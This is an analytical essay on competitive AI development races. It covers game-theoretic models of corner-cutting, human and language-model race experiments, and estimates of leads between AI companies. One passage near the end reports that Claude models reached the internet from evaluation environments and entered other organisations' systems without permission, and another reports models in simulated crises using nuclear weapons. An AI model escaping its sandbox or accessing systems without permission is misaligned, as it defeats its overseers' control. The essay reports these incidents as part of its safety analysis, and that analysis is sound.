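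This happens because cutting corners takes the prize away from a rival, and in a small population developers compare the corner-cutter with that same rival. Suppose two safe developers face a setback probability of 0.9. If one starts cutting corners, its payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.15, but its rival's falls to zero. The corner-cutter then looks like the one to copy, even though it made itself worse off.

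Adding competitors to each race has a similar effect for a different reason. When five developers from a large population race at once, the upper boundary is 0.94, because one unsafe developer is enough to leave the safe ones with nothing. The lower boundary stays at 0.33.

### Long races

If the prize is a million rounds away, it adds almost nothing to the payoff of any one round, and income from current products matters more. In the baseline example, two safe developers then each earn 1 per round, which is half the product income minus the cost of safety. Two unsafe developers each earn 2, unless they have a setback. If nobody can detect unsafe work, safety is better for the group only when the setback probability is above 0.5.

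Conditional safety does much better here than in a short race, because losing one round no longer matters. It beats unsafe development whenever the setback probability is above 0.25. As a result, when the probability is between 0.25 and 0.5, developers adopt safe development even though they would earn more by taking risks. *To regulate or not* therefore concludes that risk-taking may need encouragement.

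This conclusion depends on a questionable assumption in the model's payoffs. A conditionally safe developer with an unsafe rival acts unsafely in every round after the first, but the payoffs omit its risk of a setback. If it bore the same risk as its rival, conditional safety would win only when that risk was above 0.5, and the conflict would disappear. The threshold is the same in the supplement's analysis, where a setback ruins both developers. The case for encouraging risk-taking in long races is therefore much weaker than the case for restraining it in short ones.

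### What published models leave out

Several evolutionary models of the AI race include differences between players, but not in capability. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), rewards and sanctions can leave developers with different speeds. Han explains that a sanction slows both the unsafe developer and the one that imposes it. *Both eyes open* models two populations, companies and regulators. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closer to modelling capability gaps, combining an evolutionary model with a study of how people behave when they fall behind.

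*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the modelling of AI development and regulation as an emerging field with notable gaps. It recommends models in which several AI products can coexist and more attention to users, institutions and public pressure. It does not list unequal capability as a gap, although this is one of the most visible differences between AI companies.

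*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models developers who race against and copy only their neighbours in a network. If all have the same number of neighbours, the results hardly differ from the baseline. If a few hubs have many neighbours and most developers have few, unsafe development becomes less common in short races, though under some conditions it still spreads against the group's interest. Making the best-connected developers permanently safe reduces unsafe development much further. In long races among 1,000 developers, one permanently safe developer at the largest hub is usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where risk-taking would have paid better. But hubs have this influence largely because they add up their earnings from many races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings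 by its number of neighbours, the benefit almost disappears. Hubs are also no faster than other developers, so the study shows what an influential company might do for safety, but not what a more capable one would do.

### A race with a faster leader

The following example extends the baseline payoffs to unequal speeds. It is an original illustration, not a published result. The speed gain from cutting corners is 1.5, the setback probability is 0.6 and the prize is worth 1 per round. The laggard has a natural speed of 1, and the leader's natural speed varies. The faster developer takes the whole prize, so its payoff equals its speed, multiplied by 0.4 if it cuts corners. These are the leader's payoffs:

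| Leader's natural speed | Safe, laggard safe | Safe, laggard unsafe | Unsafe, laggard safe | Unsafe, laggard unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (level) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When the two are level, each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does. Both end up with 0.3 instead of 0.5.

If the laggard is safe, a leader with a speed of 1.2 does better by being safe too. It wins without taking any risk and earns 1.2, compared with 0.72 if it cuts corners. The safe laggard earns nothing, but by cutting corners it reaches a speed of 1.5, overtakes the safe leader and earns 0.6. The leader, now earning nothing, then cuts corners too, which raises its speed to 1.8 and its payoff to 0.72. After that, the laggard loses whether or not it cuts corners, so it has no reason to resume safety work if that work costs anything.

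When the leader's speed is 2, the laggard cannot catch up, because it moves at only 1.5 even when it is unsafe. The leader therefore earns 2 by being safe and 1.2 by being unsafe, whatever the laggard does.

The leader is secure only once its natural speed is more than *s* times the laggard's. It can then choose as if it were alone, and it prefers safety when the setback probability is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 0.33 in this example. Safety is also better for the group above this same boundary, so there is no longer a zone where unsafe development wins against the group's interest. Below the boundary, even a secure leader cuts corners, because for it the extra speed outweighs the risk.

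In this model, unlike that of Armstrong and colleagues, an advantage below 1.5 doesn't make the leader any safer, because a developer must take either every precaution or none. If real companies can take some precautions and skip others, safety probably increases more gradually as the advantage grows.

### When a small lead is worse than none

The danger of a small lead is clearer when the probability of a setback is 0.9. Two equally capable developers can then both stay safe, since each earns 0.5 and would earn only 0.15 by cutting corners. Copying also favours this outcome in a large population.

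If one of them instead has a natural speed of 1.2, the laggard earns nothing when both are safe. It can earn 0.15 by cutting corners, so it does. The leader then earns 0.18 if it also cuts corners and nothing if it stays safe. The winner now has a 90 percent chance of suffering a setback, whereas the race between equals had no setbacks. The gap is therefore more dangerous than a tie, as can also happen in the model of Stafford and colleagues.

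The laggard in this example risks only what it earns from the race. If a setback would also destroy its other business, then at a setback probability of 0.9 it would keep to the safe strategy as long as that business were worth more than about 0.17 per round, a sixth of the value of the prize. At a probability of 0.6, the business would have to be worth more than 1. A small lead is therefore most dangerous when the laggard has little else to protect, as a start-up might, and less dangerous when the laggard is a division of a large, profitable company.

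The outcome also depends on who gets the prize after a setback. Nobody does in the baseline race, but suppose a safe leader can finish its work and collect the prize if an unsafe laggard fails. At a setback probability of 0.9, a leader with a speed of 1.2 then expects a payoff of 1.08 by staying safe and 0.18 by cutting corners, so it does better to let the laggard go ahead and probably fail. At 0.6 the two choices are worth the same, and at lower probabilities the leader cuts corners. A careful leader can therefore coexist with a reckless laggard, provided the laggard's setback is severe, likely and confined to the laggard.

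### What a leader can learn from a laggard

So far, the developers in this example have compared their own options, as in ordinary game theory. Copying works differently when developers are unequal, because one can adopt a rival's strategy without acquiring its abilities. For example, a lagging developer can copy the leader's safety rules or its decision to rush, but doing so doesn't make it as fast as the leader. McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Asymmetric evolutionary games*, contrast copying with inheritance, through which offspring can receive both a parent's strategy and its abilities.

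Suppose the leader has a speed of 2, the setback probability is again 0.6, and each of the two developers copies the other whenever the other earns more. The leader always earns more, so the laggard copies it and the leader never copies the laggard. If the leader randomly starts cutting corners, its payoff falls from 2 to 1.2. That is still far more than the laggard's payoff of zero, so comparing itself with the laggard gives the leader no reason to switch back. The laggard starts cutting corners too, and both stay unsafe until the leader's next random change. In the long run they are safe only half the time, although the leader would always earn more by being safe.

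Foster and colleagues prove a more general result. They study games in which anyone who refuses to cooperate earns more than anyone who cooperates. Under two standard copying rules, players in these games cooperate at most half the time on average, even if every one of them would gain by cooperating.

Copying a higher-earning rival can leave both players worse off. In a simple case, two players can each pay 1 into a fund, which triples the money and divides it equally. If only one pays, that player ends up with 0.5 and the other with 1.5. The player that refused would get 2 if it also paid, so paying is in its own interest. But the player that paid sees that its rival earned three times as much and copies the refusal, after which both get nothing.

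The limit disappears if players compare their current payoff with what they would have earned from another choice. Foster and colleagues tested 28,000 combinations of settings for each copying rule, and cooperation never exceeded one half. When players judged their own alternatives instead of copying others, cooperation exceeded one half in 90 percent of the combinations in which cooperating was in each player's interest. In the race, a leader with a speed of 2 that judged its own alternatives would soon return to safety.

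This method of choosing can also make a laggard less safe, even though better reasoning helps a secure leader. At a speed of 1.2, the laggard can work out that cutting corners is its only way to win, even if it has never seen anyone do it. Large AI companies know a good deal about their own options and have few comparable rivals to copy, so models in which players judge their own alternatives probably describe them better than models based on copying.

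Unequal developers probably can't be modeled as equal ones with average abilities. McAvoy and Hauert prove that this simplification works for large networks of players if payoffs only slightly influence copying, but in their simulations with a stronger influence, the average no longer predicted the outcome. Companies with billions of dollars at stake presumably respond strongly to payoffs. Averaging their abilities would also obscure the most important fact in the example, that the leader and the laggard have different reasons for cutting corners.

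### Unequal contributions to shared safety work

Developers can also share the cost of safety work that helps all of them, such as research or testing methods. Experiments on cooperation among unequal players are more relevant to this shared work than to the race itself, because in them a player that contributes more does not lose its place to a rival.

*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) reports such experiments with more than 1,600 people. In most of them, two players received money in each round and decided how much to put into a common fund. Some pairs had equal incomes, while in others one player received three times as much. In some pairs, one player's contributions were also more productive.

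When benefits rose in proportion to contributions, pairs gained the most if the richer player was also the more productive one. Players in these pairs contributed about 70 percent of their money, as equal players did, but more of it came from the more productive player. When the richer player was the less productive one, contributions fell to about 55 percent.

But when the fund paid out only if contributions reached a threshold, pairs with unequal incomes failed more often, whichever player was more productive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to different ideas of fairness, since a rich player may want both to pay the same amount while a poor one wants both to pay the same share. An earlier experiment, *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, also found that unequal incomes hindered cooperation more than unequal productivity did. It made little difference whether the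 richer player had twice or three times as much.

A wide gap between AI developers could therefore help safety research in which every contribution is useful, if the richest developer is also the best at that research. It could hinder work that is useless until complete, such as securing a whole industry against model theft, because the developers would first have to agree on how much each should contribute.

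## What do people and AI models do in experiments when they fall behind?

When people play a simplified AI race for money, they react more clearly to a rival's unsafe choices than to falling behind. Language models in the same race behave much more uniformly than people, and a sentence describing their attitude to risk changes their choices far more than their position does. Evidence from sport and finance links risk-taking to rank, but laggards do not always take the most risk.

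### The rules of the experiment

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed the race for people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. The rules resemble those of the baseline evolutionary race. Each round, both players choose simultaneously between safe development, which advances them 1 step, and unsafe development, which advances them 1.5. They then see each other's choice and progress.

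Whoever has taken more steps at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players share the prize. The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on, it has a 20 percent chance of stopping after each round, so players don't know which round will be the last. In every round, players also earn 1 point each if both choose the safe option and 2 each if both choose the unsafe one. If they choose differently, the unsafe player gets 2.4 points and the safe player gets 0.6.

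Unsafe choices raise a player's risk of a setback, which wipes out everything the player earned in the race. The risk is the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, so unsafe choices put a lagging player at risk only if it catches up.

These are the average earnings in a nine-round race against a rival that is always safe, worked out from the rules:

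| Maximum risk | Always safe | Unsafe once | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

A single unsafe choice turns a tie into a win and adds little risk, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. Raising the maximum mainly increases the risk for players who keep making unsafe choices.

### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, recording them before they collected the data. They expected participants to choose the unsafe option less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but both groups chose it about 56 percent of the time. In the 90 percent group, a winner who chose it that often had about an even chance of losing everything. The rules may explain why the two rates were so similar, since the reward for a single unsafe choice hardly depends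 on the maximum risk.

Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70 points, as a measure of their general attitude to risk. People who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to make unsafe choices in the race, although the researchers had also expected them to be.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, after participants had behaved differently than their original model predicted. This group chose unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the other two groups. But 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of those in the 60 percent group, so the groups differed in nationality as well as in the risk they faced. The differences between the groups are not significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

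### Following a rival and falling behind

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward. They chose these analyses after seeing how participants had behaved, so the findings need confirmation in a new experiment.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. Its coefficient in the fullest regression is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which means that a participant who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time would do so 65 percent of the time after the rival had chosen unsafe. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, because two people who both like taking risks will seem to follow each other. In a regression that accounts for each pair's general tendency to choose unsafe, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and is no longer quite significant (p = 0.057).

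The evidence on falling behind is weaker. In the fullest regression, each step of lead has a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048). The same participant would choose unsafe 43 percent of the time when one step ahead and 57 percent when one step behind. If the regression leaves out what participants chose in the first round, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). Both figures apply only when both players were safe in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients gives the effect of a lead in the other cases:

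| Previous round | Effect of each step of lead on unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.30 |
| Only the rival unsafe | −0.08 |
| Only the participant unsafe | +0.17 |
| Both unsafe | +0.21 |

After choosing unsafe, participants who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. Habit probably explains part of this. Both players move at the same natural speed, so a player can get a full step ahead only by choosing unsafe two more times than the rival. Players with a lead therefore tend to be people who often choose unsafe, which can hide any tendency for being ahead to make people more cautious. When the regression includes first-round choices, an early sign of habit, the estimated effect of a lead on unsafe choices becomes more negative.

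Averaged over all four cases, the results don't clearly show that falling behind makes people act less safely. In regressions that assume a lead has the same effect whatever the players did last, the coefficient is slightly positive and not significant at the 5 percent level. The paper's title therefore claims more than its data support.

### Why the winners had taken more risks

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) calculated from the same data that winners chose unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The rules guarantee a difference in this direction. Both players play the same number of rounds, and only an unsafe choice gains the extra half step, so an outright winner must have chosen unsafe more often. Being ahead could still make people safer, because the difference doesn't show how they behaved once they were ahead.

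The same rule makes the laggards in this experiment unusual, because a player who is behind has so far always been more careful than the leader. The experiment therefore tests whether people abandon safety after it has put them behind. Falling behind this way is a different problem from starting with less talent or computing power.

### A model with four strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model of 100 players to the data. The model includes the three strategies from the baseline race (always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe) and a fourth that starts unsafe and then copies the rival's previous choice.

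When payoffs strongly influence copying, the most common strategy depends on the maximum risk. At 10 percent it is "always unsafe", at 60 percent it is the copier that starts unsafe, and at 90 percent it is "conditionally safe". Pham and colleagues reconstructed the model and found that it predicts unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time in the three groups, but the actual figures were 64, 56 and 56 percent.

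Fernández Domingos and Han got a closer fit by making copying much less sensitive to payoffs and adding more random switching. With these settings, a player who earns 50 points less than another copies that player with a probability of only 62 percent, which is close to chance. A model this noisy will predict moderate rates of unsafe play under many assumptions, so the fit is weak evidence of which strategies people used. None of the four strategies responds to the size of the gap, so the model cannot test whether falling behind matters.

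Its analysis of the rules is more useful. Always choosing the safe option, whatever the rival does, is never an equilibrium, because the rival can win with one unsafe choice. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player can gain by staying behind a rival who is always unsafe. A player who starts safe and then copies this rival stays half a step behind, never faces a setback and earns about 17 points. A player who is unsafe from the start ties with the rival and earns only about 7 points on average after allowing for setbacks. When the maximum is 60 percent, the tie is worth 27 points, so staying behind is no longer better. Players who fall behind in this game may therefore hold back because winning has become too dangerous.

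### The same race with language models

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Most were small, inexpensive versions. The table compares the models with people, and its last column gives the share of players whose choices most resembled those of people who started cautiously.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Cautious starters |
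|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% |

People varied far more than most of the models did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into 11 common patterns, people showed all 11, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's players fell into three of them. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people's average but behaved quite differently, with more than half of its players fitting none of the patterns.

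The models also responded differently to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Gemini-3-Flash's rate of unsafe choices fell from 100 percent to 54 percent, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12 and 15 percent at every risk level.

Pham and colleagues measured how much different facts about the race helped a statistical model predict each player's next choice. For people, the rival's previous choice carried 48 percent of the predictive weight and the gap only 14 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 was similar, at 51 and 4 percent. The gap carried the most weight for GPT-5-nano, at 44 percent, but GPT-5-nano chose unsafe so rarely that the statistical model did no better than chance at distinguishing its safe and unsafe choices. For Claude Opus 5, the gap carried no weight. The experiment's design could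 explain this, because two copies that behave alike rarely get ahead of each other.

### More players and a sentence about risk

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using the two OpenAI models. In some races, they added a description of how much risk the company's executive liked to take. These are the shares of unsafe choices by position:

| Model and description | Leading or tied for the lead | In between | Last |
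|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, cautious executive | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking executive | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 84% | 85% | 87% |

Without a description, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as the theory that laggards gamble would suggest. With the description of a risk-seeking executive, it took more risks when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues suspect that habit distorts this result, as in the human experiment, because players that often choose the unsafe option tend to become leaders. Ties may distort the first two rows in the other direction, making leaders look more careful, because all players count as leaders when everyone has been safe.

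Adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. The number of players also changes the payments in each round, so these figures do not isolate the effect of competition.

The description of the executive affected the models' choices much more than their position did. Pham and colleagues tested seven models with these descriptions, including two that are not in the table of two-player results. Across the seven, changing the description from the most cautious executive to the most risk-seeking one raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a company lets AI agents make development decisions, its instructions about risk could therefore matter more than the agents' knowledge of who is ahead.

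It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues checked this only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 37 percent of questions that required working out the current state of the race. Its share of unsafe choices also varied from zero to about a third when Pham and colleagues presented the same rules through different stories. The larger models may well do better, but without the same check, some of their apparent strategies could be mistakes.

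### When time is running out

In the AI race experiment, anyone who falls behind can always hope for another round. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied what happens when a deadline removes that hope. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, 12 of which had a deadline. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war.

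GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended crises but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. These results fit the theory that a laggard gambles when waiting means losing, though the sample is small and the scenarios also differed in other ways. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, so there was no sign of the discouragement effect in the simulation.

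### Weightlifters close to the medals

Professional competitors have more at stake than people who can win £2 online. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. Each athlete has six attempts and announces a weight before each one. A heavier weight earns a better score, but the lift is more likely to fail. The announced weights make it possible to measure how much risk an athlete chose separately from how well the lift went.

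Athletes took the least risk in first place. Risk increased from first place to sixth, then fell, and from about 17th place it was no different from the leader's. These comparisons are between the same athlete's attempts in a single competition, so they do not simply reflect differences between strong and weak athletes. In sixth place, an athlete announced a weight at least 1.8 kg heavier than in first, about half the usual increase between attempts. The difference was about 0.9 kg in simpler estimates that do not fully correct for how earlier results affect rank.

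Weightlifting competitions provide the best field evidence that competitors who fall behind take risks only while they can still catch up. Medals make the top places much more valuable than the rest, so athletes ranked just below those places have the most to gain from a risky lift.

Leaders chose safer weights but did not perform better. At a given weight, an athlete was at least 10 percent more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero attribute this difference to pressure at the top.

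However, *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* found no evidence of extra risk-taking by professional teams that were behind at the start of the final stage.

### Fund managers who could lose their jobs

Mutual funds compete in a similar way, because investors move their money to the best performers. Chen and colleagues found that funds in the top fifth attract markedly more new money than the rest. Brown, Harlow and Starks reported in 1996 that managers who were behind at midyear then increased their risk more than the leaders did. But Busse (2001) found in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* that this pattern disappeared when he used daily returns instead of monthly ones. The monthly data had given biased estimates of the funds' risk.

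Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They measured how much risk managers intended to take, using the shares that American funds held from 1980 to 2003. Managers who were behind at mid-year increased risk more than the leaders did in rising markets and less in falling ones, and the difference was larger when the market rose or fell more strongly. In a falling market, even the winners attract little new money, and a manager with poor results is more likely to be fired and less likely to find another job.

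Leaders sometimes take more risk than laggards. *Fund Family Tournament and Performance Consequences*, by Zhang, Ding and colleagues, found this among British funds competing within the same company, and the leaders' extra risk tended to pay off. *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* (Basak and Makarov, 2010) shows how this can happen even when everyone wants to win. In its model, the rewards for beating the average grow ever more steeply, so managers gain by differing from the rest. A leader has more money to invest, so the same risky share moves its final result further. Leaders therefore buy shares, and laggards differ by holding safe bonds.

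### What carries over to AI companies

The field evidence suggests that risk-taking depends on what decision-makers would lose if a gamble failed, as well as on the size of the gap. A boom in AI probably resembles a rising market for fund managers. Investors reward the winners generously, and executives and researchers who fail can find other work. Lagging developers may therefore take more risk in a boom than in a downturn, when a failure could close the company or end a career. But a downturn would not make a company careful if it expected to close anyway.

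The reaction to a rival's unsafe choices may transfer less directly to AI companies. In the experiment, players saw immediately whether their rival had been safe. AI companies can see a rival's releases, but usually not the tests it skipped, so they may respond to rumours or to the rival's speed alone. A fast release could look unsafe to competitors even if the company had done all its safety work.

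Neither the experiment nor the field studies include a disaster that harms everyone. A participant's setback doesn't hurt the rival, and a failed lift hurts only the athlete's own placing. This evidence can't show whether fear of a shared disaster would deter laggards from taking risks. The studies also don't show how a company would decide, because the participants and athletes had no safety team, board or regulator that could overrule them, and no investors who could press them to go faster.

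## How large are the leads today, and what have leading companies done with them?

The leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than a year ahead of China's. The American advantage in computing power is much larger, at about nine to one. So far the leaders have made little use of either advantage to slow down. They have mostly asked governments to slow the whole field. Anthropic has also delayed one training run, but forecasters think this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

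### Leads in months and in computing power

In the passage StanislavKrym quotes from the second essay, Amodei also writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Like the few months between American companies, this is an upper limit, so the usual gaps are smaller. Amodei has a reason to call the gaps short, because a short gap makes Anthropic's own delay look more generous. But *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) also puts the American research lead over China at a few months, although a longer lead would have helped its case that the United States has room to slow down.

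Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this makes the American lab's research only perhaps 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't run every experiment at once. That is close to the square root of 3.5, so taking the square root is a rough way to convert other gaps in computing power into differences in research speed. On Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had less than 1.7 times Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025, which would make its research less than 1.3 times as fast if nothing else differed.

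| Comparison | Lead in months | Ratio of computing power | Rough ratio of research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Rarely more than a few | Below 1.7 | Below 1.3 |
| A leading US lab and its Chinese counterpart | Rarely more than 6–12 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| The United States and China, each pooling all its chips | Rarely more than 6–12 | 9 | 3 |

Amodei's figure covers only companies at the frontier, and it is harder to estimate how far behind smaller American developers are. The square-root rule suggests that a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would do research about a third as fast. If it relied only on its own discoveries, it would fall another eight months behind every year. In practice it can learn from published research and hire people from the leaders, so the gap probably grows more slowly.

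### Why the measures disagree

A lead measured in months depends on how fast developers are progressing. If progress doubles in speed, a capability gap that used to take a year to cross takes six months, even though the two models are as far apart as before. Anthropic's reported doubling of speed could therefore make leads look shorter than they did in 2025, even if no laggard has caught up.

Benchmarks, standard tests of what a model can do, compare capability directly, but the size of the gap depends on the test. If a leader scores 60 on one test and a laggard scores 45 but has been gaining 5 points a month, the laggard is about three months behind. On an easier test, both might score 98, which would hide the gap. On a much harder test, the leader might score 20 and the laggard 2, and the laggard would have improved too little for anyone to estimate when it would reach 20.

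A good score also shows only that a developer has a capable model, not that it can build the next one. A laggard can get much of the way to a capable model by distillation, training its own model on the outputs of a better one. Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by distilling American models, stealing their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or copying research secrets.

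Computing power measures what a developer could do next, so it can show a large gap where the tests show a small one. But the two are hard to reconcile completely. If the leading American lab were already doing research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, its lead would grow by almost 11 months a year, and after several years it would exceed Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months. Either Chinese developers have copied a great deal, or following is much easier than leading, or chips have mattered less than the conversion implies. Parrack expects chips to matter more as AI does more of the research, because a lab with more chips can then also run more AI researchers. The small leads seen so far neither confirm nor refute this forecast about the next few years.

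### The models outsiders cannot see

Most outside comparisons use released models, which can lag well behind the models a company has internally. Two companies might release equally good models on the same day, even though one finished training its model a month earlier and the other four months earlier. The second company would be about three months ahead, but no benchmark would show it. That lead is as large as the gap Amodei describes between American companies.

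No regular public measure of this internal lead appears to exist, and the lead changes when a company holds a model back. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, anyone who compared released models would have underestimated what the company could build. A rival that relied on the comparison might have thought it was level with OpenAI or ahead.

The internal model may matter most for safety. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in testing. Rivals may learn how capable an internal model is only from these incident reports.

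### The calls for a slower pace

Employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which has 1,386 signatures. They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI, and Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer.

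They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they promised nothing on behalf of their employers. Their reason was that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, said more bluntly in a personal comment that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

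A statement without commitments can still be useful. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate. If each company would race when it expects the others to race, and slow down when it expects them to slow down, a public list of senior people who want the option of slowing down could change those expectations. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Ilya Sutskever, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing AI development would work only internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

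Amodei's September essay went further and proposed a plan. Companies would first let in embedded evaluators. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace of AI together, while the United States sought cooperation with China on safety and kept the export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic could take the first step alone, but the steps that would slow development need other companies and governments.

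Amodei also rejects a pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed that. His call for a slowdown, the best known from a company leader, is therefore conditional on his own country staying ahead.

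### What Anthropic's delay costs it

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

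Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods and testing them in smaller experiments, so pretraining can start with a better training recipe.

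Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait, as an experiment, before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. This acts directly on the feedback loop that worries the employees who signed the July statement, because a new model cannot immediately help to build its successor. Amodei wants legislation to impose a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, on every frontier developer. Lifland gives these median estimates for the two waits, with a good deal of uncertainty around them:

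| Wait before a new model helps with research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up as AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The second row is based on the assumption, which Lifland calls generous, that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. The later milestone moves further because the wait applies again to each new generation.

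If only one company delayed, a delay of two to four weeks would fit inside a lead of a few months, but a delay of two to five months would use up most or all of it. Anthropic has taken on by itself roughly the delay that a leader could accept without losing its place, and has asked for a law requiring the longer delay, which could erase the lead of a company acting alone. Amodei does not give the size of the lead as the reason for choosing 14 days, and an experiment might start small anyway. Lifland thinks the shorter wait is also worth having as practice.

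Other steps may set Anthropic back more. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. The estimate of two to three days covers only the training delay, not this reassignment. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many people will move or for how long.

Part of the delay also protects Anthropic's lead. A company whose weights are stolen immediately loses its advantage over the thief, so even a developer that cares only about winning has reason to improve security. Better alignment has some commercial value too. These benefits make the delay weaker evidence that Anthropic will give up its position for the sake of safety, though the delay could still be sincere.

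OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the larger setback in the short run. Parrack lists it with failed training runs and forced pauses among the events that have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. But OpenAI acted after failed tests and security breaches, while Anthropic acted before any incident of its own forced it to.

### What the White House Accord commits companies to

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The document is two pages long, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives the commitment's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Mascellino, companies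 that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

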